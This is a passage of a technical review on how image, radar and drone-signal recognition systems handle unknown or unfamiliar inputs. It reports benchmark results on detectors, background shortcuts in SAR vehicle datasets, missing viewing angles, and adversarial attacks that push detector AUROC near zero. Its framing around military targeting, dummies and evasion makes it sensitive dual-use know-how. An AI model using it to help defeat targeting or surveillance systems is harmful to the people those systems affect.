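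Methods that led in these tests have not reliably kept their lead. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test of ASH on Swin-T, a network with a different internal design. ASH's average AUROC over the five ImageNet collections was 0.454, which is worse than guessing.

Better networks have since improved the scores a good deal. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on eight networks, including ResNet-50 and the much larger EVA02-L, which had broader pretraining. The table gives the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors.

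| Unknown images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures (far) | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (new) | 80.2% | 65.0% |

On the five older collections, EVA02-L's best AUROCs average about 0.95 for near inputs and 0.98 for far ones. These scores are somewhat inflated. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, which nobody can do in the field. EVA02-L's earlier training also included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that SSB-hard comes from, so the network had probably trained on many of the "unknown" categories. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports a more typical result, in which the best detector on ConvNeXt-B, a mid-sized network, still accepted 53% of near inputs and 37% of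 far ones.

The last row of the table uses mislabelled ImageNet images that show things belonging to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues verified 655 such images. Mahalanobis++, a refined version of the Mahalanobis score, gave EVA02-L its lowest FPR@95 on OpenImage-O (5.8%), NINCO (16.9%) and these 655 images (65.0%). The sampling margin on the 65.0% figure is under four points either way.

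This detector performs very unevenly. The 655 images are a selection of the most misleading unknowns, because each had already passed a human check as a member of a known class. Nobody designed them to deceive, but they are probably as close to deliberately chosen inputs as a test without an opponent can get. However, more than half of them show a close sibling of the original class, such as another breed or a related species. A military system that accepted an unlisted variant of a listed tank would be making a similar error, and its users might not mind.

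Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with text. These can work from two lists of names, one of the known classes and one of other things, and they flag an image that fits the second list better. When a language model wrote the second list, the best of them still accepted 51% of the new images as known. When the list contained the correct names of the unknown objects, the same model accepted 6%. Its features could separate most of the new images from the known classes, but only if someone supplied the names of the unknown objects in advance.

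### A classifier's uncertainty is about something else

Li and colleagues argue that such failures follow from how the detectors work, so better scores of the same kind won't fix them. MSP and energy reflect a classifier's confidence in which known label to assign. A detector has to establish whether the input comes from a different source, and training only on known classes doesn't require a classifier to learn that.

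The classifier can be unsure about a familiar image when it contains objects from several classes, as many ImageNet photographs do. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unknown images from ImageNet-OOD, whose makers had checked it for stray known objects, AUROC was only around 0.6. The classifier can also be sure about an unfamiliar image. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, every score of this type performed about as well as chance.

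Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. The energy score and two similar scores also averaged more than 60%. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, MSP accepted as familiar 56% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, 48% in Textures and 45% in iNaturalist.

Using a network's features instead of its raw scores does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that also distinguish cats from dogs.

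This is a toy network with three classes, so Li and colleagues also tried to measure the error in large networks that no feature-based detector could remove. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has, and treated the remaining error as irreducible. For the large DINOv2 model on ImageNet-OOD, this error was over 5%, which means an AUROC below 0.95. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since the classifier was linear and used only the final features, and a more flexible one might do better.

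Actual detectors did much worse than this limit, largely because they give weight to features that don't help. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a designer who has not seen the unknowns can't tell which to keep.

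The usual remedies also did not help much. Adding a feature-based score to MSP improved results on only some datasets. Methods that estimate uncertainty in a network's parameters got worse with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not unknown objects exist.

This is good evidence that the scores are indirect, but weaker evidence that they are useless. A score that measures the wrong thing can still work if it usually agrees with the right one, and EVA02-L's results on plants and everyday objects show that it often does. But the agreement depends on which unknown objects appear, and in a war the opponent can partly influence that.

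### Training on sample outliers

An obvious response is to show the network some unknowns in advance. The learnability theorems rule out a method that works for every kind of unknown, which gives reason to doubt this approach, but a method that covers the likely kinds would be enough for most purposes.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, outlier exposure had the best CIFAR-100 score on near inputs, which resemble the CIFAR-100 images, with an average AUROC of 0.883. *AOE* (2026) reports separate scores of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.767 on CIFAR-10. The training outliers came from other ImageNet categories, which look much like Tiny ImageNet. On far inputs, which look quite different from CIFAR-100, outlier exposure did worse than several methods that used no outliers.

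Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they added an explicit "unknown" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the method works only when the outliers used in training are very similar to those that appear later, a condition they consider often unrealistic.

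Researchers who fit a detector on sample outliers usually test it on other images from the same outlier collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how much this inflates published scores by testing the detector on a collection not used to fit it. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of a detector fitted directly to the network's features dropped from 0.945 to 0.747 on the new collection. A score that used no outliers reached 0.808, so fitting on outliers made detection worse there. On ImageNet, the fitted detector's AUROC dropped from 0.989 to 0.917, still above the 0.891 of the score without outliers.

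They also derived a formula for the lost separation between familiar and unfamiliar images:

$$\text{loss} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is an arrow in feature space from the average familiar image to the average image of the new outlier collection $t$, with length $\|\Delta_t\|$. The angle $\theta_t$ lies between that arrow and the average arrow for the collections used in fitting. The fitted detector keeps all of its separation when the new outliers lie in the same direction as the old ones, at an angle of zero, and loses all of it at 90 degrees. For detectors fitted to inputs that indicate which class an image is close to, the average cosine was about 0.42, which corresponds to losing 58% of the separation. The losses predicted by the formula had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. Using sample outliers to set a single constant caused no such loss,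 so the danger comes from fitting more than one constant.

An opponent who designs an object after the system is in use influences, knowingly or not, how much it resembles the sample outliers. A high score on the system designer's own samples is therefore weak evidence that the system will recognize that object as unfamiliar. Outlier training should still help against kinds of dummy that the defender has already collected. It could also help against a new design, because the opponent rarely knows which samples the system's designer used and could produce something similar by accident.

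Outlier training can also reduce accuracy on known objects. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested both on known classes under changed conditions, including noise, blur and images from other sources. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over ten points. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the same technique lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by less than half a point, so a standard accuracy test could easily miss this loss. A military equivalent would be a system that became less able to recognise real tanks in fog as it improved at rejecting dummies.

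### Pretraining, accuracy and cleaner tests

Broad pretraining has the best record of any remedy. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a simple classifier on top of DINOv2's features beat an ordinary network of the same size on every OOD test. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, without using class labels. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.990 over nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.742 for a 2023 detector built on an image-generating model. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps, and explain that a network trained on more varied data learns more features that might distinguish an unknown object.

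Some of that benefit may come from the networks having already seen the unknowns during pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. By the same reasoning, pretraining might help a system less with a vehicle that an army has kept hidden than with one that people have often photographed.

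Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that better classifiers also tend to be better at rejecting unknowns. The relationship is looser among strong networks. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy among weak and middling networks, but varied much more above about 75% accuracy, where the pretraining data mattered more. OpenOOD v1.5 reports that, contrary to expectation, two newer designs with over 81% accuracy had no clear advantage in rejecting unknowns over ResNet-50, which has 76%.

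Detectors scored poorly on older tests partly because the tests were flawed. Many of the supposedly unknown images contained an object from a known class, so a detector that accepted them was right. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eleven popular collections with small samples from which such images had been removed for NINCO. EVA02-L's average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% on the full collections to 12.2% on the cleaned samples, and on Textures it fell from 21.2% to 9.7%. With a strong network and a clean test, detectors now catch most far OOD inputs and many near ones.

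### From photographs to military sensors

None of these experiments used a military sensor, so their percentages should not be applied to one. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million training images, while the standard MSTAR radar experiment has 3,671. It is unclear whether a short list of classes makes detection harder. In OpenOOD v1.5, MSP had a higher near AUROC with CIFAR-10's 10 classes (0.880) than with CIFAR-100's 100 (0.803). The gains from pretraining are the least certain to transfer, because they come from enormous collections of photographs. Such collections may suit a daylight camera on a drone, but no public radar collection is close to that size.

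The cause of these failures is more likely to carry over to radar than the failure rates are. Training a classifier only to tell known vehicles apart does not specifically teach it to distinguish them from unknown ones, whether it works from photographs or radar. Only tests on radar data can show how often this causes errors.

Even for a camera, the photograph tests leave out the detection stage, because somebody has already chosen each image for its subject. FPR@95 counts an unknown image as accepted whichever of the 1,000 labels it gets, so the spoofing rate for the same images cannot exceed FPR@95 and is probably far lower. Evasion by a real vehicle is closer to the full-spectrum test, in which detectors rejected known objects because the conditions had changed.

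Adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing detectors, according to *OpenOOD v1.5*. An opponent without access to the network would have to guess where the errors are, and with EVA02-L the acceptance rate could be 6% or 65% depending on the guess.

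## Radar experiments on missing angles, scenes and vehicle types

The main radar collections record the vehicle, viewing angle and site for every image, so researchers can leave a particular vehicle, angle or site out of the training data and measure how much accuracy drops. Photograph collections seldom record where the camera stood or exactly what it was pointed at.

### The two main vehicle collections

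In a SAR image, the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly a patch of ground reflected the radar. A vehicle appears as a group of bright spots on speckled ground, which radar engineers call clutter. Behind it lies a dark shadow that the beam could not reach. The shadow's length depends on the depression angle $\theta$, measured down from the horizontal. On flat ground, a vehicle of height $h$ casts a shadow of length

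$$L = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

A truck 3 metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long at 15°, 3 metres at 45° and 1.7 metres at 60°. The bright spots change with the angle too.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the 1990s. Its ten vehicles include the T-72 tank, the BTR-60 personnel carrier and a bulldozer. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes views from all around each vehicle but at very few depression angles. Networks now get about 99% right on the standard test, where the depression angle changes only slightly, from 17° in training to 15° in testing. Only three of the ten vehicles also have images at 30° and 45°.

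MSTAR is old, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) calls it a key benchmark.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and trucks, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the usual total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The dataset has about 97,000 distinct images, still far more than MSTAR's 14,557.

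### What the background gives away

Researchers have known for over twenty years that MSTAR makes recognition look easier than it is. In *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (2004), Schumacher and Rosenbach compared MSTAR with a British collection and warned against overestimating MSTAR results. Recognition rates dropped on degraded images and on field data. A year later, Schumacher and Schiller showed that several methods scored well by exploiting the clutter, which was the same in the training and test images.

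Shaya reviews later experiments that measured the problem. In 2018, one group trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the right vehicle over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In 2021, another group removed the clutter from a trained classifier's test images, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%. The masking itself may have caused part of both drops, because the classifier had never seen images with pieces missing.

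Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit for a correct label among the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

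Here $N$ is the set of regions, and $v(S)$ is the network's raw score for the correct class when only the regions in $S$ are visible and noise covers the rest. The formula averages how much region $i$ adds to the score over every possible order of uncovering the regions. Suppose there are only two regions, the vehicle and the clutter, and the raw score is 0 with both covered, 4 with only the vehicle visible, 3 with only the clutter visible and 6 with both visible. The vehicle adds 4 if uncovered first and 3 if uncovered second, so its value is 3.5. The clutter adds 3 if uncovered first and 2 if uncovered second, so its value is 2.5.

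Across eight networks, the clutter received 27% to 50% of the credit. In the four largest networks it received more than the vehicle did, although all four scored above 95% on the standard test.

Li and colleagues found one reason why the grass around a vehicle in MSTAR images helps reveal the vehicle's class, when it should be irrelevant. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varies between classes, and each class has nearly the same ratio in the training and test images. All the sites were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar. When the researchers randomised the ratio, the clutter contributed less to the networks' classifications, but the larger networks continued to use its texture. The collection records, which might fully explain the pattern, are not public.

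### Removing the vehicle

A newer collection with several scenes might have solved this problem. To find out, Shaya trained a separate copy of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on photographs, on each of several versions of the images. One version had a blank square over the vehicle, and another was blank everywhere outside the square. Shaya tested each copy on images masked the same way as those it was trained on. The results are averages of three training runs.

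| What the network could see | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the blank square covering the vehicle left only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground, yet the network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. On ATRNet-STAR, the background alone gave 63.3% accuracy, about 25 times the rate expected from guessing. Vehicles in that collection are off centre, so Shaya checked whether the position of the blank square revealed the class, but position alone gave only 5.2% accuracy.

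These figures measure how much information the background carries about the vehicle, not how much an ordinary network relies on it. A network that can see the vehicle may rely on the background very little. Some of the "background" may also be shadow, because the square covers the vehicle but a tall vehicle's shadow at 15° can extend beyond it. In a 2018 experiment that Shaya cites, shadows alone gave 77.0% on MSTAR.

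The test in new scenes gives stronger evidence of reliance on the background. Shaya trained on the sandstone and bare-soil images and tested on the city, factory and woodland ones. A network that saw the whole image was 96.8% accurate on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8% accurate in the new scenes. A network that saw only the vehicle reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background was misleading the network that saw everything. Accuracy from the background alone fell from 75.6% to 6.9%. A vehicle's shadow ought to look similar on any open ground, so the steep fall suggests that most of the background signal came from the ground itself. This isn't certain, because trees and buildings can obscure shadows.

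The background accounts for only part of the failure, however. Removing it recovered 8 of the 74 points lost, and the vehicle-only network still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. One possible reason is that the square still contained much of the ground around the vehicle. It was 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle fits in a 45-by-45 box, about a third of the square's area. Another is that the vehicle's own echoes change. Liu and colleagues show that nearby buildings and trees can block the beam or add reflections that overlap the vehicle. Of the ten classifiers they tested, the best in new scenes also learned to outline the vehicle during training, and it reached only 33.6%.

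An army that trains a system on images from open test ranges and then uses it to search towns would face a similar change even if its opponent did nothing.

### What a radar foundation model changed

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images.

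Liu and colleagues compared it with HiViT, a network of the same design without the radar pretraining. In each test except the first, they trained on one set of conditions and tested on another.

| What changed between training and test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Best of ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 86.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
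| Polarisation of the radar waves | 67.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 31.4% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Azimuth | 22.8% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene | 15.8% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Radar pretraining helped a great deal with changes in the sensor but much less with changes in viewpoint or scene. Broad pretraining also helped photograph classifiers, but on these tests radar pretraining did little to close the largest gaps.

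In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X relied slightly more on the background than ConvNeXt did. The two matched on whole images, but SARATR-X did better with the vehicle removed, reaching 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden patches teaches a network a lot about terrain, though this is untested. Both networks did poorly in new scenes, where SARATR-X scored 16.8%, six points below ConvNeXt. That ranking probably means little, since Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with a different training recipe.

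### Missing angles

Liu and colleagues trained on azimuths from 0° to 60° and tested on the rest of the circle. SARATR-X scored 46.7% between 300° and 360° but only 12.3% between 240° and 300°. Nearness to the training views does not fully explain the pattern, because the sector from 60° to 120° also borders them and accuracy there was 28.9%. Symmetry is a likely reason, since a vehicle seen from 330° is roughly the mirror image of the same vehicle seen from 30°. The training views therefore effectively cover more than 60° of the circle.

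Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four depression angles, keeping the training set at 230 images per vehicle type. Each network classified images at the angles left out of its training. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% with a 30° gap and 26% with a 45° gap. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle.

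Shaya concludes that the distance to the nearest training angle largely determines accuracy. This is true of the averages, but individual results vary widely. With a 15° gap, accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%. Networks trained at 30° scored about 71% at 45°, and those trained at 45° scored about the same at 30°, but no combination of training angles got above 41.6% at 60°. The average for a 45° gap comes from only two cases.

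The paper suggests, but does not test, that the trouble at 60° arises because shadows and several other features change fastest at steep angles. This can't be true of shadow length, which by the formula above shrinks most between 15° and 30°. It could be true of layover, in which the top of an object appears closer to the radar than its base, because layover grows faster as the angle steepens.

Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images was fixed. At a 15° gap, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Each added angle left fewer images for the others. Shaya did not test adding images along with angles, as an army would by flying extra missions.

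More training images from the same angle seem to help only at nearby angles. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on about 24,000 images at 15°, nearly three times as many as Shaya used. Their network scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°, compared with 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4% for Shaya's. The two training methods differ, so small differences in score mean little, but the extra images evidently did not help at 60°.

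### A library with some vehicles missing

In these tests, the training data had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. A real reference library, the stored examples a recognition system relies on, is more likely to cover most vehicles at a given angle and be missing a few.

Shaya simulated such a library with two depression angles, A and B. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle. The other ten had all 230 of their images at A and none at B. The network then classified images at B. Shaya repeated this with a different ten each time, so that every type lacked images at B once, and compared the results with those of networks trained only on images at A.

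| Angles (A → B) | Accuracy when B is missing for every vehicle | Accuracy on the ten types missing at B | Missing types' images assigned to one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The ten missing types had the same number of training images at A in both cases. Accuracy on them fell because the network had images of the other vehicles at B. In the last row, it fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and it was 2.7% for one group of ten.

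Shaya attributes the errors to the network using the viewing angle as a shortcut. Every training image at 60° showed one of the same 30 vehicles, so the network learned to associate a steep view with those 30. The errors support this explanation. If 9.0% of the images were labeled correctly and 89.5% were labeled as one of the 30 library vehicles, then about 98% of the wrong labels came from that group. Random errors would have produced a label from that group about 77% of the time.

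A user might not notice this gap, because the same network scored 68.6% at 60° on the vehicles the library covered. Shaya warns that such a gap appears as a confident identification of a different vehicle, and proposes sending images from poorly covered angles to an analyst. The experiment does not show that the wrong identifications were confident, because Shaya counted which labels the network chose but did not measure its confidence. The network had no "unknown" output, so it had to name one of the 40 types. A confidence threshold might have caught many of these errors or hardly any.

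The result is more relevant to evasion than to spoofing, because the wrong labels could be any of 30 types. It is based on only three pairs of angles.

### Rejecting unknown vehicles

Other researchers made it possible for the system to label an image "unknown". In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested an OOD detector on unknown images that ranged from other military vehicles to pure noise. Inkawhich first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them of ships, then trained a small classifier on seven MSTAR vehicles with at most 25 labelled images of each. The remaining three vehicles served as the hardest unknowns, and these three were chosen at random for each of 250 runs.

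The detector used a version of the highest softmax percentage. Inkawhich tested it with ordinary training and with outlier exposure, which used the unlabelled images as the sample outliers. The table gives the AUROC with 25 labelled images per vehicle.

| Unknown images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The three other MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
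| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

With ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about random noise than about vehicles it was trained to recognize. Inkawhich calls this surprising and does not explain it, but it fits the theoretical result that a network can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data.

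Outlier exposure with ship images fixed the easy cases, noise and digits, but barely improved detection of unfamiliar armoured vehicles. The results with photographs were similar. Adding labelled images of the known vehicles helped more. With outlier exposure, the AUROC for the three held-out vehicles rose from 0.560 with one labelled image per known vehicle to 0.762 with ten. The simulated vehicles were harder to reject on grass than on roads, perhaps because MSTAR's own vehicles stand on grass. If so, the background influences the detector as well as the classifier.

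Inkawhich then examined the detector's scores for *known* vehicles at 30° after training only on images at 17°. They scored about as low as the three unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject most unknown vehicles would therefore also reject most known ones seen from the new angle. The system would discard real targets, or send large numbers of them to analysts, because the aircraft flew higher or closer.

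A detector's performance also depends on which vehicles are unknown. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles and treated the other five as unknown. With a quarter of the training data, one of their detectors, which compares the features of a new image with those of the training images, had an AUROC of 0.807. When they swapped the two groups of five, its AUROC fell to 0.656 and its FPR@95 rose from 60% to 92%. The AUROC of their own modified version, which uses differences between features, also fell, from 0.815 to 0.621.

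The amount of data mattered at least as much. For the first group of five, the unmodified detector's AUROC fell from 0.921 with the full training set of 1,784 images to 0.532, close to guessing, with 90 images. An army may well have only a few dozen images of an enemy's newer vehicles, so its detector would perform nearer the bottom of that range. Lee and Kim add that engineers usually tune a detector's threshold on a few sample unknowns, and that the threshold becomes less accurate as other kinds of unknowns appear.

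Some radars record a range profile, a one-dimensional trace of echo strength along the line of sight, instead of an image. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports an open-set test on measured profiles with several kinds of jamming. The system accepted 99.75% of known targets, classified 96.29% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.905. These are good results, but the closed-set task had only three classes. The AUROC also doesn't show how many unknown targets the system accepted at the lenient threshold that let in 99.75% of known ones.

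### Recognising drones by their radio signals

Drones and their controllers exchange radio signals that differ from model to model, so a receiver can identify a drone without seeing it. New and modified models appear constantly, which makes open-set recognition very important.

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, used a public collection of signals from 24 drones and controllers, plus background noise. They trained a network on 20 of the 25 classes and held out the other five as unknowns. They then generated imitation signals, kept those the network misclassified, and retrained its last stage to label them "unknown". The system rejected 96.08% of signals from the five unknown classes and correctly identified 95.12% of those from known classes. Rejection rates for individual unknown classes ranged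 from 90.0% to 98.8%, a narrower range than in the photograph and MSTAR tests.

These rates depended on clean signals. Without a step that filters out noise, the system rejected only 65.04% of unknown signals, while its accuracy on known ones barely changed (94.60%). An operator who checked only its accuracy on known drones would have missed the problem. Gao and colleagues also used only recordings made indoors, 5 metres from the receiver, or outdoors at short range, because many signals recorded from further away were too weak to use. A military receiver would often have to work with such weak signals.

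Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, went a step further and tried to learn the unknown drones after rejecting them. Their system knew 18 types and met six new ones. It measured the Mahalanobis distance from each signal to every known class and rejected the signal if the distance to the nearest class $k$ exceeded

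$$\tau_k = \mu_k + 3\sigma_k$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within that class. If those distances follow a bell curve, the rule wrongly rejects very few known signals. It sets no limit on how many unknown ones are accepted, and the paper states no overall rejection rate. The authors judge from a table of predicted and true classes that rejection worked well.

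The system then sorted the rejected signals into groups of similar ones. On average, 92% of the signals in a group came from a single type of drone. After retraining on the new groups, the system recognised about 98% of signals from the new types. It also kept its accuracy on the old types when the retraining included a few stored examples of each, but without those examples, accuracy on the old types fell to zero.

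If this works outside the laboratory, a gap may not last long, because each use of an unfamiliar drone supplies examples of it. But the experiment probably makes this look too easy. The procedure keeps only groups that are mostly one type, and checking this requires knowing the true types. In the field, someone would have to work those out another way. The experiment also used a single fixed choice of six unknown types, and Lee and Kim's results show how much that choice can matter.

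### From public data to fielded systems

In all these experiments, researchers created the gaps by leaving data out, and nobody chose an object or setting to cause errors. An opponent could not choose freely among the gaps, because the side operating the radar sets the depression angle, though the vehicle's owner has more influence over the surroundings. The averages show that both kinds of gap can substantially reduce accuracy, but not how much further it would fall if an opponent chose the conditions deliberately.

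ATRNet-STAR contains no military vehicles, and its 40 types include many similar cars. Confusing two small cars lowers accuracy as much as confusing a car with a truck, so a military user who needs only a broad category might see far fewer serious errors than 22.8% accuracy suggests. Tanks might also be easier or harder to tell apart than cars, but MSTAR has too few angles and scenes to show which.

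Most of the tests also begin with an image already cropped around one vehicle. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, systems had to find the vehicles as well as name them. SARATR-X's average precision fell from 95.5% in familiar scenes to 20.4% in new ones, and the best of six systems reached 37.2%. The measure combines both tasks, so it does not distinguish vehicles the systems missed from those they found but misnamed.

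Fielded systems could do better than these networks because their operators know the angle of every image, may be able to look again from another direction, and may hold secret collections much larger than MSTAR. But public tests are also biased toward high scores. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that researchers who use MSTAR know the test images in advance, so they can adjust their methods, deliberately or not, until the score looks good. An army doesn't know in advance which vehicles and places it will meet.

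## Experiments with a deliberate opponent and partial knowledge

The radar experiments did not search for the inputs that the system handled worst, but computer scientists who build defences do, and they test OOD detectors with and without hostile inputs. Nearly all of their studies use slightly altered digital images rather than new objects, so they are only indirect evidence about disguised vehicles. They show how far a detector's performance can fall when an opponent chooses the input, and a few compare opponents who know different amounts about the system.

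### How far detection falls

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) used the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 as familiar images and those of CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar ones. The experiments altered the familiar images to seem unfamiliar, the unfamiliar ones to seem familiar, or both, with changes so small that a person would probably not notice them. The table gives the AUROC for four ways of training the network. Outlier exposure uses ordinary sample outliers, and the other three methods also train on hostile inputs.

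| Training method | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.914 | 0.033 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| ATD | 0.801 | 0.536 | 0.605 | 0.350 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |

An AUROC of 0.002 is far worse than guessing. It means the detector scored almost every altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than almost every truly familiar one. Reversing the detector's answers would not fix this, because it would make the detector wrong on unaltered images, which it now handles well.

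ATOM, which trains only on altered outliers, gained some protection against them but almost none against altered familiar images. In a military system, protection against altered outliers makes it harder to get a dummy accepted, while protection against altered familiar images makes it harder to get a real tank rejected. A developer who tested only one of these protections could badly misjudge the system.

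Broad pretraining helped detectors with ordinary unknowns more than any other remedy did, but it gave no protection against a deliberate opponent. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) tested a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Its average AUROC over eleven image collections was 0.865 on clean images and 0.003 on adversarial ones.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports a smaller drop for a Mahalanobis detector with no special defence, from 0.968 to 0.736 under one common attack. The paper's own defended detector averaged 0.948 over clean images and five kinds of hostile ones. These tests were probably easier, because the attacks seem to have targeted the classifier's label and not the detector's score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the defended detector did slightly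 better under one attack (0.881) than on clean images (0.873), which is hard to explain if the attack was well aimed at the detector. Robustness scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the tests are the same.

### What robust training and smoothing restore

HALO penalises the network during training when a small change to an image greatly shifts the network's percentages, for both familiar images and sample outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, this raised the AUROC on altered unfamiliar images from 0.002 to 0.675 but lowered it on clean images from 0.906 to 0.834. Even at 0.675, an altered unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than a familiar one about a third of the time. HALO also scales poorly. When CIFAR-100 supplied the familiar images, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.5 with both familiar and unfamiliar images altered.

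RODEO's detector had an average AUROC of 0.837 on clean images and 0.635 on hostile ones, but the hostile scores ranged from 0.946 on handwritten digits to 0.149 on photographs of industrial parts. The scores depended heavily on the sample outliers used in training. On hostile head scans, the detector scored 0.013 when trained with ImageNet photographs as outliers and 0.686 when trained with generated images that resembled the scans.

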